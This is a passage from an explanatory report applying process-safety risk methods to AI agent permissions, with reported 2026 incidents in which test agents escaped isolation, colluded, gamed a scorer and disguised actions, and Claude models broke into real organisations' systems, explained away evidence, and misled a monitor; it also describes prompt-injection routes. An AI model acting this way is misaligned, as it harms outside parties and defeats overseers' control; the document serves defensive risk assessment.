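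The error can be very large. Suppose a plant runs ten batches a year and its cooling fails once every five years. The critical periods take up 20 of the year's 8,760 hours, so the equation predicts one runaway in about 2,200 years. If nobody ever discovers a failure until the next critical period, the true rate is one every five years. The equation understates the danger more as the time at risk gets shorter.

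The plant can make the discount valid by confirming that the cooling works before each critical phase, so that only failures during those two hours matter. Bridges and colleagues recommend alarms for low water pressure and high water temperature, and procedures that forbid operators from starting the critical phase when the cooling has failed.

A corrupted instruction in the purchasing agent's memory behaves like the tripped pump, because it can wait there until the payment rights open. Let t be the time at risk and u the share of failures outside the open hours that survive unnoticed until the next opening. The probability that a failure meets open payment rights is then

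p = t + (1 − t)u.

The agent's own errors, such as a misread price, usually leave nothing behind, so for them u is 0 and p is 0.01. But if every hijack leaves an instruction in memory, u and p are both 1 for hijacks. Errors and hijacks each account for $6,000 of the original loss. The errors now cost $60 a year and the hijacks still cost $6,000. The total is $6,060, about 50 times the advertised $120.

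The firm could search the agent's memory before each opening, just as the plant checks its cooling. If the search finds 90% of the waiting instructions, u falls to 0.1 and the total loss falls to about $714. Most of the discount now depends on the search, so the firm has to test the search regularly too.

### The dispute over credit

Engineers disagree about whether analysts should lower a risk estimate for such conditions. Bridges and colleagues advise against it in most cases, mainly because plants test their safeguards on a schedule and review any change that might weaken them, but rarely do either for enabling conditions. If a process goes from being in the dangerous state a tenth of the time to half the time, the old figure may stay in the assessment for years. Bridges and colleagues have also seen analysts add such factors just to bring a scenario under the company's risk limit.

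People were already having this argument around 2010, when CCPS considered publishing a book of guidance on these factors. Bridges and Dowell recommended against the book, but many of the committee's members already used the factors and overruled them. Bridges then joined the writing committee, where he mainly contributed warnings about misuse.

Paul Baybutt, a process safety consultant, argued in 2014 that leaving such factors out overstates the risk. Bridges and colleagues accept a similar point about conditional modifiers, at least for companies that measure harm in deaths. If the firm ignored the closed payment rights and kept its estimate at an overstated $12,000, it might spend $5,000 a year on a control that could save it no more than $120. If closing the rights never lowers the estimate, the assessment also gives the firm no reason to close them.

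Bridges and colleagues would deal with overestimates by relaxing the limit instead of lowering the estimate. They suggest that companies tolerate a calculated risk of one in 10,000 a year for an accident that kills several people, and one in 1,000 for an accident that kills one. A high estimate and a lenient limit may roughly cancel out across a whole plant. But this approach doesn't help anyone choose between two designs, because a process that is dangerous all year gets the same score as one that is dangerous for a single day.

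The two sides are closer than they first appear, since Bridges and colleagues do use selected conditions when someone can validate them on site. What matters is how likely it is that the condition doesn't hold as claimed. Let e be the chance that the firm is mistaken and the payment rights are in fact open all the time. Ignoring failures that wait, the probability to use is

p = (1 − e)t + e.

When t is 1 per cent, even a 2 per cent chance of being mistaken raises p to about 3 per cent and the expected loss from $120 to $358. An assessor who says that an AI system has no internet access is claiming that t is zero. In that case p = e, so the estimate depends entirely on how likely that claim is to be wrong.

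### Testing network isolation as a safeguard

"No internet access" can mean that a computer has no network hardware, so the affordance is absent, or that its settings block outside connections. In the second case, the affordance is present behind a safeguard, and the assessor should give that safeguard a failure probability instead of removing the internet from the fault tree.

Bridges and colleagues list seven attributes that a protection layer must have before an analyst relies on it. They wrote the list for chemical plants, but it transfers fairly easily to network isolation.

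| Attribute | What it requires of network isolation |
|---|---|
| Independence | It still works when the AI system misbehaves, and doesn't share a weakness with the other safeguards |
| Functionality | It blocks every route out, including routes through shared internal services |
| Integrity | The assessor claims no more risk reduction than its design and management justify |
| Reliability | It stays closed for the whole of a run, even if the run lasts more than a day |
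| Validation, maintenance and auditing | People test it, repair it and keep records |
| Access security | Only authorised people can open a connection |
| Management of change | Someone reviews the isolation before a new tool, machine or outside partner goes into use |

Testing deserves particular attention because an open connection is usually an unrevealed failure. Nothing stops working when a sealed computer becomes connected. If isolation silently fails λ times a year and someone tests it every T years, the chance that it is down at a random moment is roughly

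λT / 2,

as long as λT is small. If it fails once in ten years, a yearly test leaves it down 5 per cent of the time, while a weekly test leaves it down only 0.1 per cent of the time. Without tests the chance keeps growing, and a connection that someone left open on the first day simply stays open.

A statement in the prompt that the model has no internet access has none of these attributes, because it blocks nothing. An instruction not to use the internet is better, but it is not independent. It works only if the model obeys, and the isolation is there to contain the model's misbehaviour.

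### Isolation failures in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, covers the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' messages and reasoning. They relied heavily on help from AI models that they describe as often unreliable.

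OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another as well as from the outside world, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. The agents all installed software from the same internal repository, whose makers had not designed it to keep users' activity separate. An inventory might have listed that repository as a harmless convenience, even though it connected the agents to one another.

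Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, which led to the attack. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents also disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, always on a small scale. An investigator reconstructing such an incident from its logs has to allow for disguised actions.

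A barrier that would almost certainly hold against one agent may fail against many. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each agent working alone has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If 1,200 try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. The chance is higher if agents can share what they discover. Assessors therefore have reason to state how many agents a safeguard must contain before they count it as protection.

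OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic published the results nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model broke into an outside organisation's real systems.

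In each run, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew until Anthropic checked, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either.

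In September, Anthropic revised this account. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

| Model | Runs | What happened | How the model treated signs that the target was real |
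|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a production database | It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | It explained them away and continued |
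| Internal research model | 1 | It broke into a company's systems | It eventually accepted them and stopped |

The six runs in the July report amount to about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. That ratio is a poor guide to what a model will do when it has a live connection and a task it can't finish. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally came closer to measuring this when it tested Mythos 5 on a similar exercise and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. The tasks weren't the same as Irregular's, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable, but they differ by a factor of several thousand.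 The AISI figure is much closer to a peak risk, and it is the one to use for runs with an open connection.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal their environments by default and verify the seal before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the seal under close supervision, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor runs in real time. These steps mostly address validation and functionality in the table of attributes, but confirming that tasks are solvable instead makes the model less likely to look for another way to finish.

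Anthropic also had good reason to keep testing its own environments. When it reviewed recent internal evaluations, it found no model breaking through a sealed boundary, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used. None of them led to a break-in elsewhere.

Milder problems continued where models were deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier break-ins. It still cut off live web access for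 its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). That removes the affordance only if the new isolation works, so Anthropic will have to keep testing it.

### Assigning causes in the Anthropic case

The break-ins from Irregular's environment had at least three contributors: the open connection, the false statement in the prompt and the model's conduct. Let T be the top event, in which a model breaks into a real organisation's system during a test that should have been sealed. Let M be the model attacking something outside the exercise, O the open connection, and S the failure of everything else that might have stopped it, such as live monitoring. Then

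T = M·O·S.

The model's conduct is the direct cause because the attack starts the harm. The open connection is a safeguard with an unrevealed failure, rather than an enabling condition, because nobody intended it to be open. In AISI's test, the connection was open by design, so it counts as an enabling condition with a probability of 1.

The false statement isn't a separate term in the equation, because a model can attack real systems without it. Nobody had told Mythos 5 that AISI's test was offline, and it still took unsanctioned actions in a fifth of the runs. The statement belongs under M because it may have made the attack more likely. It was false only because the connection was open, so the same misunderstanding removed the barrier and misled the model about its environment. An assessor who treated O and M as independent would therefore have underestimated the risk.

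How much effect the statement had depends on whether the models really believed it. In July, Anthropic thought they did, largely because they kept describing the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had decided that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

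The evidence for biased reasoning is fairly strong in the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the result of each action from the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only 1 per cent of its actions.

To test for recklessness, Anthropic restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without the added evidence. So correcting the model's beliefs would not have been enough unless the correction was unmistakable.

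AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion from their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

Some of these experiments also help to answer a more practical question, which is what would have prevented the harm.

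| Repair | Evidence | Would it have prevented the break-ins? |
|---|---|---|
| Close the connection | The models could not have reached any outside system through it | Yes, all of them |
| Tell the model that it is on the real internet | An unmistakable notice stopped Mythos 5 from publishing by its original route in every rerun, though in 22 per cent it looked for a simulated way to do so | Probably for Mythos 5, but Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real |
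| State which systems are in scope | A reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it came last, and in 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier | Sometimes |
| Use a newer model | In a simulated version of the task, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, against about 80 per cent for Mythos 5 | Less often, but not reliably |
| Block dangerous actions as they happen | Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests | Probably |

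In July, Anthropic thought it likely that a prompt with a clear statement of scope would have kept Claude off the internet. Later experiments suggest this was optimistic for Mythos 5. The model took nearly 1,900 actions during the incident, so a statement at the start would have come many actions before any damage, and the reminders lost much of their effect after three turns. A rule in the opening instructions may stay effective for longer than a reminder given mid-run, but the reruns didn't test that. The case for a clear scope is stronger with Opus 4.7, which went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

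The protection from monitoring would also have depended on which monitor was running. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reviews transcripts, including the model's reasoning, after the fact. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. With the reasoning removed, leaving little more than actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. In terms of the seven attributes, the monitor wasn't independent of the failure it was meant to catch.

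Closing the connection is the only repair in the table that clearly works in every case, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the models believed. If the cause of an accident were whatever would have been best to fix, the open connection would be the cause.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software and environment around the model. Press reports such as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated its explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected. At the end of August, Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and the two faults in the models. In September, it called the configuration error the "proximate cause" and said that the error had exposed a second failure, misaligned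 behaviour that pre-release testing had missed.

"Proximate" normally means nearest to the harm, and the model's attack was nearer than the configuration error. The September wording still improves on July's because it lists both failures instead of choosing between them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) avoids naming a single cause. AISI writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and separately examines how the model's conduct contributed.

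The choice of top event explains much of the difference. Someone who wants to prevent break-ins from sealed tests should start with the seal. But customers use Claude every day with an internet connection that is supposed to be open. For harm in ordinary use, O is always 1, so closing the connection isn't a fix, and the risk depends on the model's conduct and on whatever monitors it. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack, and its released models also run with safeguards that were switched off in these tests. That is plausible, although the October report shows milder forms of the same persistence in other kinds of work.

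The model's behaviour also has its own causes. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with a few tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, for example by accepting that a blocked task was impossible, and another version without them. It released the second because employees found it much more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference. Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

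Even so, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR says that outside investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like developers to retrain models with parts of that data removed. This would compare models with and without the data, just as an assessor would compare them with and without an affordance.

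## Deciding which affordances to grant

A firm that buys an AI model usually can't retrain it or search its training data. It can decide which affordances to connect and how far each one extends. For the purchasing agent, it can take the decision in this order, starting with the cheapest tests:

1. Decide whether an agent should do this job at all.
2. Leave out affordances that do nothing for the job.
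3. Narrow the permissions on the rest.
4. Find combinations that complete a course of harm, and break them.
5. Compare the remaining sets of affordances by their value and expected loss.
6. Repeat the procedure when something changes.

### Context, affordances and permissions

The first three steps follow a framework that Stix and colleagues designed to prevent loss of control. The framework begins with the deployment context, meaning what the system will do and where. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe damage, and if complexity and short reaction times would help the damage spread. The framework's examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. An AI system that helps an army select targets is in a high-stakes context, but one that transcribes the army's old documents is not. Assessors should also trace how a failure could cascade into connected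 systems. Stix and colleagues would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

For each affordance, the assessor asks whether the task needs it, works out every action it could enable, and uses permissions to rule out as many harmful actions as possible. Each permission should be the minimum the task requires, and the assessor weighs its benefits against the loss of human oversight. The assessor also considers whether a more capable system could manipulate someone into granting it more affordances or permissions.

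Stix and colleagues apply this to an assistant that summarises and answers email. They remove its internet access, because the user can supply any facts a reply needs. They also remove its permission to delete messages, since archiving clears the inbox just as well and the user can undo it. The assistant could leak any file on the computer by attaching it to an email, so they suggest limiting its file access to one folder, to which only the user can add files. It can check the calendar for free times without seeing what the appointments are.

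One reason to start with a system's surroundings is that researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, what skills make up those capabilities, and how much of each would be dangerous. The thresholds that developers had set by 2025 were hard to compare. Anthropic had one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind had one for a model that had already made AI development substantially faster. Neither company defined its threshold in terms of loss of control. A policymaker can restrict a system's internet access without waiting for researchers to settle these disagreements.

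The framework still requires some idea of what the system can do with an affordance, because nobody can list every action it enables otherwise. The test of necessity is easier to apply but can be too strict. The purchasing agent doesn't strictly need memory, since buyers could retype their notes about suppliers every week, yet the benefits of memory might far outweigh its risks. Strict necessity makes more sense for catastrophic risks, where nobody can estimate the expected loss well enough to compare it with the benefits.

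### Least privilege

Security engineers call the rule behind these restrictions least privilege: a person or program should have only the access that its task requires. The purchasing agent has to pay suppliers, but a full bank login would also let it pay strangers or pay the same bill twice. A narrower permission might be:

*The agent may pay a supplier on the finance department's list, at the account number on that list, for an order that is still open, up to the value of that order. The permission ends when the order closes.*

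The bank and the accounting system allow payments only to suppliers on an approved list, which the agent can't edit. If the agent follows instructions on a web page to pay a stranger, the bank refuses the payment. A false account number in the agent's memory does no harm, because the payment system uses the number on the list. But if the agent misreads a price and orders ten times too much from an approved supplier, the payment meets every condition they enforce, so the approval check has to catch the mistake.

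The condition about open orders matters even when the payee and the amount are already limited. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The firm allows payments of that size to that vendor, but nobody has asked the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI recommends tying an agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for new commitments.

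Instructing a model is a weak way to enforce a permission. Stix and colleagues mention a user who asked OpenAI's Operator agent just to find the cheapest option, but the agent bought it, even though OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before making purchases. In another case, an agent deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to change the code.

OpenAI also suggests finding an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone else has to make another decision. The firm's employee checks a new payee or order only before the first payment. If the employee misses a fraud, the agent can make all 35 payments in the worst branch of the event tree, for a loss of $175,000. If the employee checked again before each round of payments, the maximum would fall to five payments, or $25,000.

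### Rules about combinations

Two permissions can each look reasonable and still be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns users never to give one agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to an attacker

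Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is describing a minimal cut set. Let L be a leak of private data, H the agent's obedience to a planted instruction, and U, D and X the exposure to untrusted content, the access to private data and the route out. Then

L = H·U·D·X.

Removing the model's exposure to untrusted content, its access to private data or its ability to send data out prevents this kind of leak, however often the model would obey an attacker. A filter that looks for attacks only reduces the chance that the model obeys one. Willison notes that vendors often claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

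Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this reasoning from stolen data to other harmful actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent must have "no more than two" of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

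Meta describes three ways to protect an email assistant from attack, each restricting a different affordance. The first assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, so the attack never reaches it. The second has no access to sensitive data, so an attack can't expose any. The third can write only to trusted recipients, unless a person has checked the draft.

The firm has fewer options for the purchasing agent, because the agent's payment account is a sensitive system (B) and every payment changes something outside it (C). Removing the account would remove both, but the agent could then no longer make purchases. The firm can either replace the open web with price lists from trusted suppliers, which removes the agent's exposure to untrusted content (A), or keep a person in charge of approving payments.

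The rules cover different harms:

| Course of harm | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A web page makes the agent send the supplier list to a stranger | Covered | Covered |
| A web page makes the agent pay a fraudster | Not covered, because the attacker doesn't need private data | Covered |
| The agent misreads a price and orders too much | Not covered | Not covered |
| A web page makes the agent recommend a bad supplier to a buyer | Not covered | Not covered |

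Meta acknowledges the gaps in the last two rows. It lists harms the rule does not cover, including the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges and milder results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

The firm already follows the Rule of Two if its approval check counts as supervision, but it still expects to lose $12,000 a year. Without the check, it would break the rule and expect to lose $120,000. If it kept the check and switched to trusted price lists, the hijacks would stop, but the agent's own errors would still cost $6,000. Following the rule is therefore a good minimum, but it doesn't measure how much risk remains.

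Persistent memory can also defeat Meta's rule, which applies within a session. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, so the model starts without the earlier text. An agent could read an untrusted page on Monday, save an instruction from it, and use the payment account on Tuesday without browsing the web. Each session would have no more than two of the properties, but the attack would succeed. The firm can prevent this by treating anything the agent saved after reading untrusted content as untrustworthy input.

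### Choosing a set

The rules about combinations can exclude a dangerous set of affordances, but several acceptable sets may remain. The firm then has to compare the benefits of each set with the harm it is likely to cause.

Suppose memory saves the firm $5,000 of work a year. For an agent that can only make payments, memory adds $1,500 to the expected loss, so it is worth granting. If the agent also has web access and code execution, memory adds $9,000 and isn't worth granting. The firm therefore can't decide whether to grant memory until it knows what else the agent will have.

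Suppose web access and code execution are also worth $5,000 a year each. The table leaves out the value of making payments, which is the same in every row.

| Affordances besides payment | Value | Expected loss | Value minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500 | −$500 |
| Web access | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Memory | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Code execution | $5,000 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
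| Web access and memory | $10,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Web access and code execution | $10,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| Memory and code execution | $10,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| All three | $15,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 |

The best choice is web access and code execution without memory. A manager who assessed each affordance separately would choose a worse set, even with the right figures. Adding any one of them to the basic agent increases expected loss by no more than $1,500, which would lead the manager to approve all three. Removing any one from the full agent saves at least $6,000, which would lead the manager to remove all three.

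Applying least privilege to memory can change whether it is worth granting. Suppose the firm lets the agent remember prices and delivery times but not account numbers, and this keeps the full $5,000 of value. A hijack can then no longer recur the following week, although a misread price still can. With all three affordances, hijacks cost $1,500 a year and errors $6,000, for a total of $7,500. Subtracting this loss from the value leaves $7,500, slightly more than without memory.

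That $500 advantage is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, and a system with restricted memory could still repeat a large ordering mistake for weeks. A cautious firm might reasonably prefer the set of affordances without memory, whose worst incident in the event tree costs $25,000.

The firm can choose among 2ⁿ sets of n optional affordances, or 1,024 sets if n is ten. Once it has a model of the losses, it can compare them all in a spreadsheet. The values of the affordances are harder to estimate, and they may not simply add up, since code for comparing long price lists is worth less to an agent that can't download the lists.

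### Reviewing changes

The best set of affordances may change when the firm adds a tool or replaces the model. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before any expansion of affordances, including new tools and plugins, weaker guardrails and release to more people. The audit would involve a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests of the system. They also suggest that an advanced agent might have to ask a person before it goes online, spends money, runs code or starts new copies of itself.

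A full audit of every new plugin would be excessive for most firms. Process plants face a similar problem, and they use a procedure called management of change that can be as brief or as thorough as the risk requires. US rules require covered plants to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. DOE (2004), a US Department of Energy handbook, reproduces five points that a plant must address before each change. The firm could use them when someone asks to add unrestricted memory to an agent that already has web access and code execution:

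| Point to address | The firm's answer |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Buyers waste time retyping notes about suppliers |
| Effect on safety | The expected loss rises from $3,000 to $12,000 a year |
| Changes to procedures | Someone must search the memory for false account numbers every week |
| Time period | A three-month trial |
| Authorisation | The head of finance, because the worst incident rises from $25,000 to $175,000 |

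Memory mainly makes existing hazards worse, so a form that covers only new hazards would miss most of its effect on risk. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-67-355*, a state rule on process safety, requires plants to consider both new hazards and the worsening of existing ones. Any review of AI affordances needs the second category to account for multipliers such as memory.

The federal rules exempt a "replacement in kind", which OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, defines as one that satisfies the design specification. A new pump of the same type can qualify, but a new AI model generally shouldn't, even if it connects to the same tools. In the payment trial by Chen and colleagues, two Claude models with the same tools responded in opposite ways to requests to pay twice.

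Temporary changes need review too. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Management of Change* (2001) describes a fire at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in November 1998. A storm had cut off power and steam, leaving a drum partly full of hot, tarry oil. More than a day later, the staff had to empty it without a written procedure. Part of the drum felt cool and the sensors on its surface read about 230°F, so they thought it was safe to open. The core was still hot, and the escaping vapour caught fire and killed six people. Calculations would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool.

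The Board concluded that management of change should cover abnormal situations as well as new equipment, and that workers need clear limits so they know when a situation requires review. It also recommended that riskier changes be approved by more senior people. For the firm, an abnormal situation might be an urgent order on a day when the agent can't make payments. An administrator who connects the account for an hour has changed the system, even if nobody installs anything.

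### How permissions accumulate

Some new affordances are never reviewed because nobody at the firm decides to grant them. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector change data. Suppliers also change default settings. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* records that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several paid plans. This mode lets Anthropic's coding agent do more without asking for approval.

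Users can also combine harmless tools into a dangerous set. Willison points out that the Model Context Protocol encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and that any tool able to load an image from the web could send stolen data out. Sometimes a single tool is enough, such as one for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that could read public messages an attacker might have written, open private code, and publish the results.

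The number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190, so reviewing each new tool on its own covers a shrinking share of what could go wrong. Stix and colleagues describe each change in a system's capabilities, context, affordances or permissions as another "roll of the dice".

The firm can look for accumulation in its own records. Warning signs include:

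- a permission that the agent hasn't used for months
- temporary access that has outlasted its task
- a connector with actions that it didn't have when the firm approved it
- a tool or password that has no owner
- an exception that administrators keep granting
- employees who approve almost everything, and do so faster than they used to

The last sign may indicate what Goel calls approval fatigue, or it may mean that the agent has improved. The firm should therefore test the check by occasionally submitting a wrong order and seeing whether anyone stops it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues more generally that developers of advanced AI should track whether controls remain effective over time, as well as evaluating their models.

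### The case against restriction

Every restriction also blocks some useful work. For example, a firm that denies its AI purchasing agent web access may pay higher prices all year to prevent a fraud that would never have happened. Stix and colleagues accept that restrictions have this drawback, and it is one reason they expect society to reach a state of vulnerability.

Strict controls can even increase the risk, because people may stop using the restricted tool. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards alternatives with less oversight. Suppose a new restriction halves the purchasing agent's expected loss to $6,000, but some buyers move their orders to a personal agent with the old affordances and no approval check. If that agent did all the purchasing, the firm would expect to lose $120,000 a year. If a share s of the work moves, the expected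 loss is

$6,000 × (1 − s) + $120,000 × s.

This exceeds the original $12,000 once s is above about 5 per cent. The firm should therefore find out what its buyers actually use, because the official agent's records would show only the improvement.

This is a strong argument against clumsy restrictions, but some controls hardly affect ordinary work. Goel rates human approval as highly secure but slow and restrictive of an agent's autonomy, and narrow access credentials as slightly less secure but faster and less restrictive. These ratings are Goel's judgements, but they fit the purchasing agent. A buyer who orders from a listed supplier would never notice that the bank blocks payments to everyone else. When a control does block a task, OpenAI recommends telling the operator which limit applied and what evidence would justify an exception. It also suggests starting with narrow access and widening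 it as more evidence shows that the limits work.

Allowing exceptions makes persuasion a risk again. A capable agent that can ask for more access may argue for it well, and a hijacked one may repeat an attacker's argument. In their example of an email assistant, Stix and colleagues think the risk of manipulation is probably low if the assistant can't ask its user for more permissions. But an agent that can never ask will fail at some legitimate tasks, and its users may look for another tool.

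A compromise is to let the agent request access but not argue for it to the person who decides. The request would go to someone other than the user waiting for the result. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the system it would change and the destination. The firm's own software could fill in those details instead of the agent. If the agent asked to "complete the supplier update", the reviewer would then see a payment of $5,000 to an account the firm has never used.

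## How AI risk frameworks count affordances

A reviewer can refuse a single $5,000 payment to an unknown account. But to decide whether the agent should have a payment account at all, the firm needs a rule for how much an affordance adds to the risk. AI companies, public bodies and researchers have published risk frameworks that contain such rules, at least implicitly.

To see how the rules differ, suppose the purchasing agent has web access, memory and code execution but cannot make payments, so the firm expects no unauthorised payments. The firm then connects the payment account, and the expected loss rises to $12,000 a year.

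| Way of counting | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model's capabilities with a threshold | One rating | The same rating |
| List each affordance as a source of risk | Three entries | Four entries |
| Give each affordance one point | 3 points | 4 points |
| Multiply the factors in each course of harm | $0 | $12,000 |
| Reassess when an affordance changes | The old assessment | A new assessment, using one of the other methods |

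Most of the frameworks deal with disasters far larger than a bad payment, and their authors would not apply them to this agent. The example only tests whether a framework's result changes much when a new affordance supplies the last step needed to cause harm.

### Thresholds that assume the tools

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. The framework covers harms such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI was still applying this version in September 2026.

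Some of the thresholds assume that the model has certain affordances. One Critical threshold for biology applies if a model "can be connected to tools and equipment" and then complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. One cybersecurity threshold describes a "tool-augmented model". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

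These thresholds measure something close to what Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capability. OpenAI tests for it with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). It treats the result as a lower bound because better scaffolds may appear later. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on thresholds, called critical capability levels.

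In the formula f × p × s, assuming that a model has the tools means setting p to 1. Fire engineers do the same when they assume that anything flammable will ignite, and a developer that can't predict where its model will be deployed has good reason to do so too. If a model can't cause a certain harm even with every tool, nobody has to check its deployments for that harm. But once a model crosses the threshold, its rating is the same for dangerous and harmless deployments. The purchasing agent's model, for example, would be rated the same whether the firm expected to lose $12,000 or nothing.

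OpenAI considers affordances again when it chooses safeguards. It may argue that a misaligned model is safe because the model "lacks access to output channels or mechanisms to persist" for long enough to do the harm. OpenAI also says it will identify, for every safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and a minimum level it must reach. An assessor should likewise treat missing access as a safeguard that needs both an argument and a measurement. The measurement matters as much as the argument, since the isolation around OpenAI's own test agents failed in July 2026.

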